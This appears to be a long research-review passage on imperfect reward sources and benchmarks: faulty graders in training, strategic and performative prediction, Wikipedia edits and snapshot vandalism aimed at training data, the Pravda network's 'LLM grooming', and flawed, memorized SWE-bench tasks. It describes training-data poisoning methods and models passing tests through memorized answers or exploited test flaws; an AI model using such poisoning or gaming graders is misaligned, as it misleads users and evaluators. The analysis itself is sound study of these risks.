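Errors in a real record may not do much damage. Much of the earlier work on faulty graders assumed random errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that the effect of such errors depends on the share of right answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Training still improves the model, only more slowly, if this difference is above zero, and makes it worse if the difference is below zero. For example, a grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a difference of 0.5, so the model still improves. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tests the same idea on code by flipping test results at random.

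Real test suites accept the same wrong program every time, so their errors don't average out as random ones would. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect by training a small coding model on 250 programming tasks, once with the tasks' original tests as the reward (about three per task) and once with a stricter set (about 105 per task), with everything else the same. The original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that the stricter ones rejected, and about 48% of these were verifiably wrong. Yet after 400 training steps, the model trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new tasks, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75.

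The likely reason is that the model never learned to exploit the tests. Wrong programs made up about the same share of rewarded programs at the start of training as later, and untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. Zhang limits the finding to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short training runs. The finding is good evidence that a flawed artifact can work as a reward source for a while, but it may not hold for a frontier model that trains for much longer and is better at finding flaws.

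### When people change what is measured

All of these experiments hold the artifact fixed. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) provides the basic model for cases where people respond to it, as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects, and Contestant sees the rule and may alter what the rule measures, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so Contestant gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance, and makes a change only if it costs less than that.

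In their example, a school admits students by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Suppose each book costs 0.02 and the school requires 100. A family with 50 books can buy 50 more for 1.0, so it does, and nobody reads them. Jury's best reply is to require 199 books. A family with 100 then needs 99 more, at a cost of 1.98, and buys them. A family with 99 needs 100 more, at a cost of 2.00, and doesn't. The rule again admits exactly the families the school wanted, but deserving families with fewer than 199 books must now buy books they have no use for. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) studies this burden.

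The same comparison explains why an old record that was rarely abused can suddenly attract abuse. Planting a false claim in an encyclopedia takes time and may damage the reputation of whoever does it. That may not be worth the effort and risk when only a few hundred readers will see the page, but it may be when a chatbot will repeat the claim to millions, even if the encyclopedia and its rules haven't changed.

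The model also has some empirical support. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short posts from a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. They simulated spammers who change their posts to get past a filter. Their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and they had misjudged how hard it was for spammers to change their posts.

### Retraining on a record that responds

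A developer might hope to keep up with such changes by retraining. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) work out when repeated retraining stabilizes. They call a prediction performative if making it changes the thing it predicts, which can happen without anyone gaming the system. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a navigation system sends drivers to the fastest route, and so many follow its advice that the route becomes congested.

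Write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use. A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest expected loss, among all available models, on the data that it produces itself. In symbols,

θ* = the θ that minimizes the expected loss on D(θ*)

Retraining a stable model on the new data gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

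ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε is the most the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. For the loss, γ is the minimum curvature, and β limits how fast the slope can change as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the gap between successive models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, the gaps shrink toward zero. Otherwise, retraining may never settle.

Suppose a model estimates how long a good answer is, and a forum shows that estimate to people as they write. Without the estimate, answers average 100 words, and each word in the estimate adds half a word to what people write. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1, and here ε = 0.5. The first model estimates 100 words, and people respond by writing 150. Repeated retraining moves the estimate to 150, then 175, then 187.5, approaching 200. If each word in the estimate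 added 1.2 words instead, the estimates would go from 100 to 220 to 364 and keep growing.

The model is accurate at 200 words only because people have doubled the length of their answers to match it, and nobody has checked whether readers benefit. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs even worse cases, in which retraining converges to the model that, of all those available, has the highest loss after people respond to it.

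### Where the assumptions fail for volunteers

Strategic classification fits a paid promoter quite well. The promoter wants a particular outcome, can estimate what it costs, and will study the rule. The model fits the volunteers who maintain an artifact much less well, mainly because Contestant, the player being classified, can alter the input or leave it alone but can't quit. An editor tired of removing promotional text may stop editing.

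Costs also differ between people. The best results of Hardt and colleagues require "separable" costs, where each state is assigned a number and the cost of a change is the new state's number minus the old one's, or zero if the result is negative. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this requirement strong and somewhat unrealistic. On a volunteer site, a trusted editor of ten years can make a change that other editors would immediately undo if it came from a new account, so the cost of a change depends on who makes it. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) drops the assumption that Jury knows the costs and lets them vary between people, but its participants still act to get a better classification.

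Success in Jury is also clearly defined, because there is a true answer that gaming doesn't change. Votes and helpfulness ratings may have no such answer. If raters on Community Notes began to judge notes differently because so many came from machines, X would have no second set of ratings to show which judgments were right.

Performative prediction makes no assumption about people's motives, but its basic version assumes they respond to a given model, θ, in the same way every time. The model therefore always produces the same data, whatever came before. But communities' responses also depend on their past. Editors who left during a flood of machine-written text won't necessarily return when a developer withdraws the model that caused it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions with memory, which suit this case better.

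Communities can also respond abruptly. Volunteers may tolerate machine-written contributions for months and then vote to ban them, so a small change in a model can produce a very large change in the data. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example of an abrupt response, in which the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining makes the model's prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever, because no stable point exists.

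### When optimization improves the record

Optimization is also a thorough way to find errors, and people can fix the errors it finds. In the selection formula, if repairs cut the error variance from 4 to 1, the expected quality of an answer that scores 3 rises from 0.6 to 1.5. But someone has to check the high-scoring answers against something other than the score. Without that check, nothing in the formula would make the error variance fall.

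Reward models can improve in this way when people keep labeling the optimized model's newest answers. Gao and colleagues calculated from their fitted curve that splitting the same amount of optimization into k freshly labeled rounds would add β · d · log k to the final quality. Going from one round to four would help as much as going from four to sixteen. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a gold model as the labeler. The reward models became more robust, especially when they kept the data from every round. But for most methods the gains had shrunk by the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

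Those rounds improved the reward but nothing that people use. The artifact improves only if its maintainers learn about the errors and have time to fix them. Zhang shows that finding the errors can take little work. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and flagged those that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. The flags predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Maintainers of a test suite could use these flags to decide where to add tests.

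Whether outsiders' efforts can improve an artifact depends on what they can change in the model. Strategic classification assumes that nothing Contestant does affects the true answer, which rules out improvement. Performative prediction allows it. For example, Kehrenberg and colleagues describe school districts that predict which students may not graduate and then give them extra help, so predicting that a student will fail can help that student graduate.

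For an encyclopedia, much depends on whether it is easier to make a real improvement or a fake one. If editors reliably remove unsourced claims, a company that wants a statement to stay on a page may find it easiest to provide a good source, which helps readers. If the editors are overwhelmed, it is easier for the company to insert the claim without support than to prove it.

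## Editing Wikipedia and other sources to influence models

Search engines gave people a reason to edit Wikipedia for machines long before chatbots did. Google and its rivals ranked sites partly by the links pointing to them, so a link from Wikipedia could raise a site in the results even if no reader clicked on it. *Wikipedia modifies handling of "nofollow" tag* (2007), in Wikipedia's community newspaper The Signpost, describes a 2004 contest with a prize for the top Google result for the made-up phrase "nigritude ultramarine". Somebody created a Wikipedia article about the phrase, an edit war followed, and Wikipedia locked the page until the contest ended. In a later contest, for the phrase "Global warming awareness 2007", one entrant created a spam Wikipedia entry with a link to his own site, according to iTnews in *Wikipedia shuts out link spammers*.

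English Wikipedia responded in January 2007 by adding a tag called nofollow to the external links in its articles, after co-founder Jimmy Wales changed his mind and asked for it. Search engines ignore links with this tag when they rank sites, but the links still work normally for readers. Google, Yahoo! and MSN had introduced the tag two years earlier to deter spam on blogs, and nearly all the other language editions of Wikipedia already used it. Critics complained that useful sites would lose credit they deserved. One critic, Philipp Lenssen, suggested removing the tag from links that had stayed up long enough for editors to have reviewed them. Matt Cutts, Google's specialist in link spam, supported the change and thought the incentive to add spam was now "massively reduced".

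Some people kept adding links anyway, hoping that readers would click on them. *Link Spamming Wikipedia for Profit* (2011) assembled the first collection of such spam and found that it reached few readers, because the spammers relied on their links staying up and Wikipedia's diligent editors removed them.

### Why an edit that few people read can pay

The nofollow tag worked because a link's effect on rankings is separate from its use to readers. But a model learns from the same words that people read, so any text that editors leave on the page is also available for training.

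An edit to a Wikipedia page with a dozen readers a day can still influence a model, because developers copy obscure pages along with popular ones. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) report that Wikipedia is weighted up about three times in The Pile and two to five times in RedPajama and Dolma, all of which are public training sets. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial data service, suggests that AI developers include Wikipedia several times in their training data.

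An edit to Wikipedia can change a chatbot's answers within days if the chatbot looks Wikipedia up. *Researchers pursue link between Wikipedia and AI*, a blog post by the commercial agency Beutler Ink, describes how a photograph of the reporter Maxwell Zeff replaced one of Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, in Spiegel's Wikipedia article. Within 48 hours, AI products were returning Zeff's picture when he searched for Spiegel. This is only an anecdote, but the products were probably retrieving the picture, since two days is too short for developers to have retrained their models.

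### The animal-advocacy study

*Small edits, large models* is the most direct attempt so far to measure how an editing campaign affects models. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are a loose group of volunteers who add sourced material about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. They had made 125 edits to 115 pages. The researchers had a stake in the result, because Gnauck belongs to the group and Brazilek works for an organization called Compassion Aligned Machine Learning.

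The study used 80 questions about animal welfare, such as "What is Aldi's animal welfare policy?", and 90 questions about other facts about the same companies and people, such as how many stores Aldi has. If the edits had a specific effect, it should appear only in the answers to the animal-welfare questions.

They first used TrackStar, a gradient-based attribution method. A gradient is the set of small changes to a model's weights that would make it better at predicting a given text. If a document's gradient points in a similar direction to a question's, training on the document should help the model with the question. They took 36 animal-welfare sections from 31 of the pages and paired each with another section of the same article, such as the company's history. They then ranked all 72 sections for each question, using Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. Animal-welfare sections made up 68%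 of the top five for the animal-welfare questions and 52% for the others, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

This isn't surprising, since text about hens should be more relevant to a question about hens than a company history is. The sections were also compared only with one another, not with the rest of Llama's training data. The calculation works for any text, even text the model was never trained on.

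To examine cause and effect more closely, the team used a method called MAGIC, which estimates how a model's predictions would change if one document had been missing from its training. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 236 passages, half from the group's edits and half chosen at random from other Wikipedia articles. MAGIC worked backward through the training steps to estimate each passage's influence, and the team repeated the process with five different orderings of the passages. In every run, the ten most influential passages for the animal-welfare questions all came from the group's edits. For the other questions, four to six of the top ten came from the edits.

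The edits' average advantage over the control passages was 6 to 30 times larger on animal-welfare questions than on unrelated ones. But the small advantage on unrelated questions was still statistically significant in four of the five runs, so the paper's claim of "no effect" there is a little too strong.

Specific, dated facts had the most influence. *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, the team's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a passage about Olive Garden that made the top ten in four of the five runs. The passage describes the parent company's promise to phase out eggs from battery cages and a campaign group's complaint about slow progress. Scorecard ratings and brief statements of a politician's position rarely ranked near the top.

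Finally, the team fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the 118 animal-welfare passages and another on the 118 control passages. They compared the models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time.

| Model | Perplexity on animal-welfare text | Perplexity on control text |
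|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on the group's edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on control passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The model trained on the edits had 32% lower perplexity on animal-welfare text than the one trained on control passages. The abstract calls this text "held-out", meaning the model hadn't trained on it, but the methods section describes testing the models on the same two sets of passages used to train them. Models generally predict a text better after training on it, so this experiment adds little.

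### Would the effect survive in a large model?

The group's edits made up half of the fine-tuning text, but they would be a tiny part of a large model's pretraining data. If the 118 passages averaged 400 tokens and a developer trained on each of them nine times, they would account for about one token in 35 million in a training set of 15 trillion tokens.

Brazilek and colleagues argue that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in a frontier model than in their experiments. In their worked example, they divide the large model's 15 trillion tokens by the roughly 1 trillion they assume for the small model's pretraining. They then divide by nine, because Wikipedia gets three times the normal weight and the model trains on it three times, which gives about 1.7. But they measured the effects after fine-tuning on 236 passages, not after pretraining on a trillion tokens, so 1 trillion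 is the wrong baseline.

Many of the facts in the edits also appear in news stories and press releases. This would reinforce the edits, but it also means that a model could have learned those facts without the edits.

The edits may still affect large models. A passage about a supermarket's egg policy competes mainly with other text about that policy, and for a small chain there may be hardly any. An edit could plausibly matter a good deal then, but the study doesn't test this.

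The researchers acknowledge that their models were small, and that they measured how well the models predicted text rather than what a chatbot tells people. They also had no animal-welfare text by other writers as a control, so they can't separate the influence of the group's framing from that of the topic. Readers who commented on the summary proposed better tests. One was to compare claims that are on Wikipedia with equally plausible claims that aren't, matched by how often they appear elsewhere. This test would also have to allow for the many sites that copy Wikipedia. Another was to find a model trained when only about half of the edits existed and test it on all of them. An open model trained on a copy of Wikipedia from a known date, such as Olmo 3, might suit this test if some of the edits were made before that date and some after.

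Other commenters objected to the practice itself. One expected Wikipedia's administrators and regular editors to take it badly, and another accepted the study's reasoning but thought the strategy was wrong.

### Advocacy, covert promotion and vandalism

Editing Wikipedia with AI in mind can be legitimate. In their letter to *Nature*, *For more reliable AI, academics should edit Wikipedia*, Finney and Baleta (2025) urge researchers to do this because models will spread the encyclopedia's mistakes as well as its good content. Baleta works for Wikimedia UK, a charity that supports Wikipedia. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians cite their sources, and Brazilek and colleagues report that the Wikipedians' edits survived normal review.

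Accurate edits can still change an article's emphasis. A long section about hens in a restaurant chain's article may be entirely true but still give readers and models the impression that hens are the main thing to know about the chain. Wikipedia's rules allow groups to invite newcomers to improve coverage of a subject, but not to recruit people to sway a dispute among editors. Such efforts also attract political suspicion. *Wikipedia donations go toward paying liberal activists to rewrite articles*, published by the conservative Washington Examiner, accuses Art+Feminism, a group with funding from the Wikimedia Foundation, of trying to use Wikipedia's influence over AI.

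In covert promotion, someone edits an article while hiding an interest in its subject, as when a company's publicist edits the company's article from an anonymous account. The text may be true, slanted or false. Editors can check its sources, but they can't account for a conflict of interest they don't know about. Vandalism is deliberate damage, and editors usually remove it within minutes.

A model in pretraining learns from text regardless of why somebody wrote it, so an edit's influence depends largely on how long it lasts. A well-sourced addition may stay up for years and enter every new copy of the encyclopedia. Covert promotion lasts until somebody notices it. Most vandalism disappears before a developer could copy it.

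### Short-lived edits in dated copies

Developers mostly train on snapshots of Wikipedia that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that if an editor removes a false sentence ten minutes after the foundation copies the page, the sentence stays in the snapshot. Models trained on that snapshot years later can still learn from the false sentence.

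The team made no edits to Wikipedia. They used its public records to estimate that vandals could have got text into 6.5% of the articles in a single copy of English Wikipedia if nothing else had stopped them. The researchers note that limits on rapid editing and bans on abusive accounts would make damage on that scale unlikely. However, earlier research had shown that much smaller amounts of planted data could alter a model's behavior. The same method showed that 22 of 35 other language editions were more exposed than the English one. Training sets in those languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

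They proposed that the foundation hold each copy and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They calculated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much vandalism in the copy. Copying articles in random order would also help. Neither measure would catch a subtle change that looks valid to a human reviewer. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

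Wikimedia has since given data users better ways to screen edits. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* describes a score that estimates how likely editors are to undo an edit. A developer can use it to decide whether to wait for the next version of the page. The score flags some edits that look harmless. In Wikimedia Enterprise's own example, an edit to the 2024 Summer Olympics article got a 72% chance of reversal, though the editor had made more than 1,600 edits and described this one as an attempt to simplify one table cell. A developer who discarded every high-scoring edit would probably lose many honest ones.

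The service also passes on a mark that keeps new articles out of search engines until they are 90 days old or an editor has reviewed them. The mark is the nearest equivalent to nofollow for AI training, but it works only if developers respect it. By January 2026 the service's customers included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity, according to Constellation Research's *Wikimedia Enterprise adds more LLM providers* (2026).

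The free copies are also now monthly, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page, whereas English Wikipedia had two a month when Carlini and colleagues studied it. Fewer copies mean fewer chances for vandalism to be included. But none of these changes is the holding period that the team proposed, so a developer who trains on the free copies still has to check them for vandalism.

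### Networks that publish for chatbots

People who can't get a claim past Wikipedia's editors can publish it on their own websites. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in a year and that leading chatbots repeated its false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions.

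NewsGuard concluded that the network's main goal was to influence chatbots, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a research group, had warned a month earlier that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people, as Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). People who study the network call this tactic "LLM grooming".

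The evidence for this intent is mostly circumstantial. Millions of recycled articles make more sense if they are meant for software, but nobody has produced instructions or plans from the people who run the sites. Pulse-Z quotes the disinformation expert Nina Jankowicz, who told the British parliament that the network was filling a gap left by a decline in news about Ukraine, but it could do that whatever its owners intended. Lawfare also distinguishes grooming from cases where a false story spreads so widely across the web that chatbots pick it up by accident, so a chatbot repeating Russian propaganda doesn't prove that anyone targeted it.

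Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect on answers than NewsGuard had. In April 2025 they gave 13 prompts based on the network's claims to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited the network's sites in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, and only four of those answers used the sites to back up a false claim.

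About a third of the other 30 presented the network's sites as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified a site as a source of disinformation.

The team criticizes NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false along with those that repeated it. Their own study was small, covering one day and only English prompts, and the companies have since replaced all four models.

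The researchers attribute the citations to *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Three prompts concerned broad claims that major news outlets had debunked, and none of the 96 answers to these cited the network. All 34 citations came from the 320 answers to narrower prompts, about details that hardly anyone else had covered. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations in answers to all kinds of prompts.

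That doesn't quite follow. A network trying to influence chatbots would do best where it had no competition, so it could succeed by filling data voids and fail everywhere else. The researchers themselves note that people can create such voids deliberately. Riddle also argues that the two sets of findings are compatible. The citation pattern shows that the network had little effect on well-covered subjects, but it can't show whether anyone was trying to manipulate the chatbots.

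It also doesn't show that the articles changed any model's weights. When a chatbot cites a page, it most likely found the page through a search while answering. If it repeats a claim without a citation, it may have learned the claim in training or found it in a search. To tell which, researchers would need to test models with search turned off, preferably models from both before and after the network began publishing.

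Both studies tested chatbots, so they didn't measure whether Wikipedia's editors had cited the network's pages. Such citations would give the network's claims a second way into training data, where developers give Wikipedia extra weight. The citations would be most likely to survive in Wikipedia articles that few editors watch.

Alyukov and colleagues recommend that search engines warn users about data voids and work with news organizations to fill them. Finney and Baleta's appeal to academics follows similar logic, since a planted claim has less influence on a subject that reliable writers have already covered.

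## Software tests and fixes as a coding benchmark

Open-source software projects publish their bug reports, fixes and tests, so these records get into training data without anyone adding them deliberately. AI developers also use them to grade coding models. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, came out in 2023. OpenAI has since helped clean it up, abandoned the cleaned version, and recommended a successor, which it also abandoned within five months.

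### What the tests were written for

A software test is a short program that runs part of a project's code and checks the result. Developers often add one when they fix a bug, to show that the fix works and to catch any later change that brings the bug back. On GitHub, a site where many projects keep their code, the process usually starts with an *issue*, a public bug report or request. Someone then proposes a change in a *pull request*, and the maintainers review it and decide whether to merge it into the project.

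Tests save maintainers a lot of reading. Chiang (2026) reports in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that the project behind the file-transfer tool curl runs 200 automated jobs on every pull request, and nobody reviews the pull request until it passes them all. But a person still decides whether the change solves the right problem in a way that suits the project.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how SWE-bench builds each task from an issue that one of 12 Python projects had already resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own patch. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. Tests from the original pull request, which fail on the old code and pass after the human fix, check whether the patch solves the problem. Regression tests, which pass both before and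 after the human fix, check whether the patch has broken anything else. The patch counts as correct only if it passes every test.

The benchmark uses a project's tests to grade any fix a model might write, without anyone reading the code, although in the original project those tests only had to check one known fix that a maintainer also read.

### From 1,699 problems to 500

In one of the original tasks, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, noticed that a setting called "copy" had no effect and asked whether they were missing something. The maintainers decided to retire the setting. Their test passes only if the code gives a warning in the exact words they chose while discussing the pull request. A model would fail if it made the setting work instead, or if it retired the setting with a differently worded warning.

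In 2024 OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators set out to remove problems with vague descriptions or with tests that might reject valid fixes. They had 93 Python developers examine 1,699 problems. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 on both flaws, and the team dropped it if anyone gave a 2 or 3 or reported another major flaw. The developers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the team dropped 68.3% in all.

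The team built SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems, from the roughly 540 that remained, keeping as many of the hardest as possible and choosing the rest at random. The best published score for GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set has a larger share of easy problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so the old tests had probably been rejecting valid solutions. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the answers.

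### The February 2026 audit

SWE-bench Verified scores became a standard part of new model announcements. Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were causing the slowdown and published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and passed only patches that shared some arbitrary detail with the original fix. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for features that the task description didn't mention. Another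 5.1% had other flaws.

One of the narrow tests comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, programmers' notes about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this added a function named `get_annotation`, and the new test file imports that function by name.

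A model could fix the problem equally well but call its function `read_type_hint`. The benchmark's test file imports `get_annotation`, so it would stop with an import error before checking any diagrams. The patch would fail even though the name `get_annotation` appears nowhere in the issue.

An example of a wide test comes from sympy, a mathematics library. A developer fixed three bugs in one function with a single pull request, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

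These tests work well enough for the projects they were written for. Pylint has a function called `get_annotation`, so its test runs normally and its maintainers have nothing to fix. The test became flawed only when someone paired it with a description that didn't mention the function's name.

The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full 500. A model that solved everything else and failed all of these would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. The true share may be higher, since the audit left out the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably. The audit was also much more likely to find tests that reject right answers than tests that accept wrong ones, because it looked at problems the model tended to fail. The research group Epoch AI had earlier put the share at 5% to 10%, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

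### What the models remembered

OpenAI also tested whether models had seen the answers in training. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, tests and original fix, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and could change its approach as it went. Another model judged how much task-specific information the three models revealed.

All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 was given part of a sentence saying that the login code in Django, a web framework, shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It reproduced the fix exactly, including a check for a missing password that the sentence doesn't mention. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the description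 and the fix, down to the line numbers.

GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked the questions, so it might have revealed some answers. OpenAI had a second judge check for this in the strongest cases. OpenAI published examples rather than a rate, so the probe shows that contamination affected all three models but not how many of the 500 tasks each had memorized.

### Why the two flaws are worse together

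An unfair test requires a detail that nobody could reasonably work out. If no model has seen the answer, nearly every model fails the test and their ranking hardly changes. But a model that has memorized the answer passes because it reproduces that detail. If the test is fair, a good model can pass even without having seen the answer.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, also from Django, requires a new setting called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a setting with this name around version 4.1. That information was in the release notes Django publishes to tell users what has changed. A developer who removed every copy of SWE-bench from the training data would probably have left those notes in.

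Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the industry's gain over the previous six months. Memorization can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model solves 85% of the 418 problems without known flaws and has memorized nothing. It gets 355 correct answers, or 71%. Another solves only 80% of them but has memorized the missing detail for half of the 82 flawed ones. It gets 334 + 41 = 375, or 75%, and ranks higher although it is worse at fixing bugs. This distortion grows as models improve, because once they can all solve nearly every fair problem, most of the remaining differences in their scores come from the flawed ones.

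OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same.

### The successor

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI, a company, had released it as a harder benchmark built in a similar way, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Verdent's *What is SWE-bench Pro* reports that another 858 tasks are held out and 276 come from private code. In OpenAI's contamination probe, the models had memorized much less of SWE-bench Pro, and none could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

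In May 2026 the company Datacurve released a coding benchmark, DeepSWE, along with an audit comparing it with its rival SWE-bench Pro. The audit took 30 random tasks from each benchmark, collected three attempts from each of ten model setups, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve had an obvious interest in DeepSWE doing better, and the language model it used as a judge could also make mistakes.

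But OpenAI soon reached a similar conclusion. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then examined each flagged task in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one broken task, in which the description asked for a single space but the hidden test required two. OpenAI put the overall share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

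By then the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is hard to reconcile with fair grading. According to the engineers, the main flaw in 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests checked too little, which makes those tasks easier to pass. Another 24.7% had flaws that could make a good patch fail. A model that failed all of those and passed everything else would have scored 75.3%. The top model must therefore have passed at least 5% of the benchmark, about 37 tasks, by guessing or remembering unstated requirements.

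Tests with these error rates might still be useful as a reward. If Datacurve's figures are right, the tests accept about 76% of correct patches and 8.5% of wrong ones. Under the rule from *Rate or Fate?*, training a model with them as the reward should improve it, provided the errors behave like random ones. Using the tests to rank the best models is harder, because those models' scores often differ by only a few percentage points.

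OpenAI blames the source material. People wrote these issues and tests to collaborate, often over long discussions, and a test in a pull request checks one specific change. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks for models. DeepSWE already does this. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks that Datacurve wrote from scratch, with hand-written graders that check the code's behavior rather than its implementation. Nobody submits the solutions to the projects, which limits contamination but also means the projects gain nothing from them.

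Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard should be trusted without an audit trail. The audit trail should include the results of any audits, the unstated requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the benchmark.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

The audits mostly checked whether tests reject good patches. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines how often patches that pass the tests would be rejected by a project's maintainers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, hired four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench. They reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

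Maintainers can be inconsistent or strict, so METR also had them review 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower when graded by maintainers than when graded by the tests.

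Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the reported problem, despite passing every test. The mix of reasons for rejection differed between models. Much of the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus came from patches that would previously have failed the tests and now passed, but whose code the maintainers found too poor to merge.

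The comparison is a little unfair because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is now old. METR also found weak evidence that the maintainers' verdicts were improving more slowly than the test scores, but this result depended on which models METR included.

In METR's study, the maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had *failed* the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI had picked out problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests should be most common. With only 27 issues, the true rate could also be several times higher than the one METR observed.

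More recent models still fall well short when maintainers help set the criteria. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, worked with open-source maintainers on *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) to grade whether code is fit to merge. A patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. The same models scored 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version, which had smaller tasks, so the low scores reflect harder tasks as well as higher standards.

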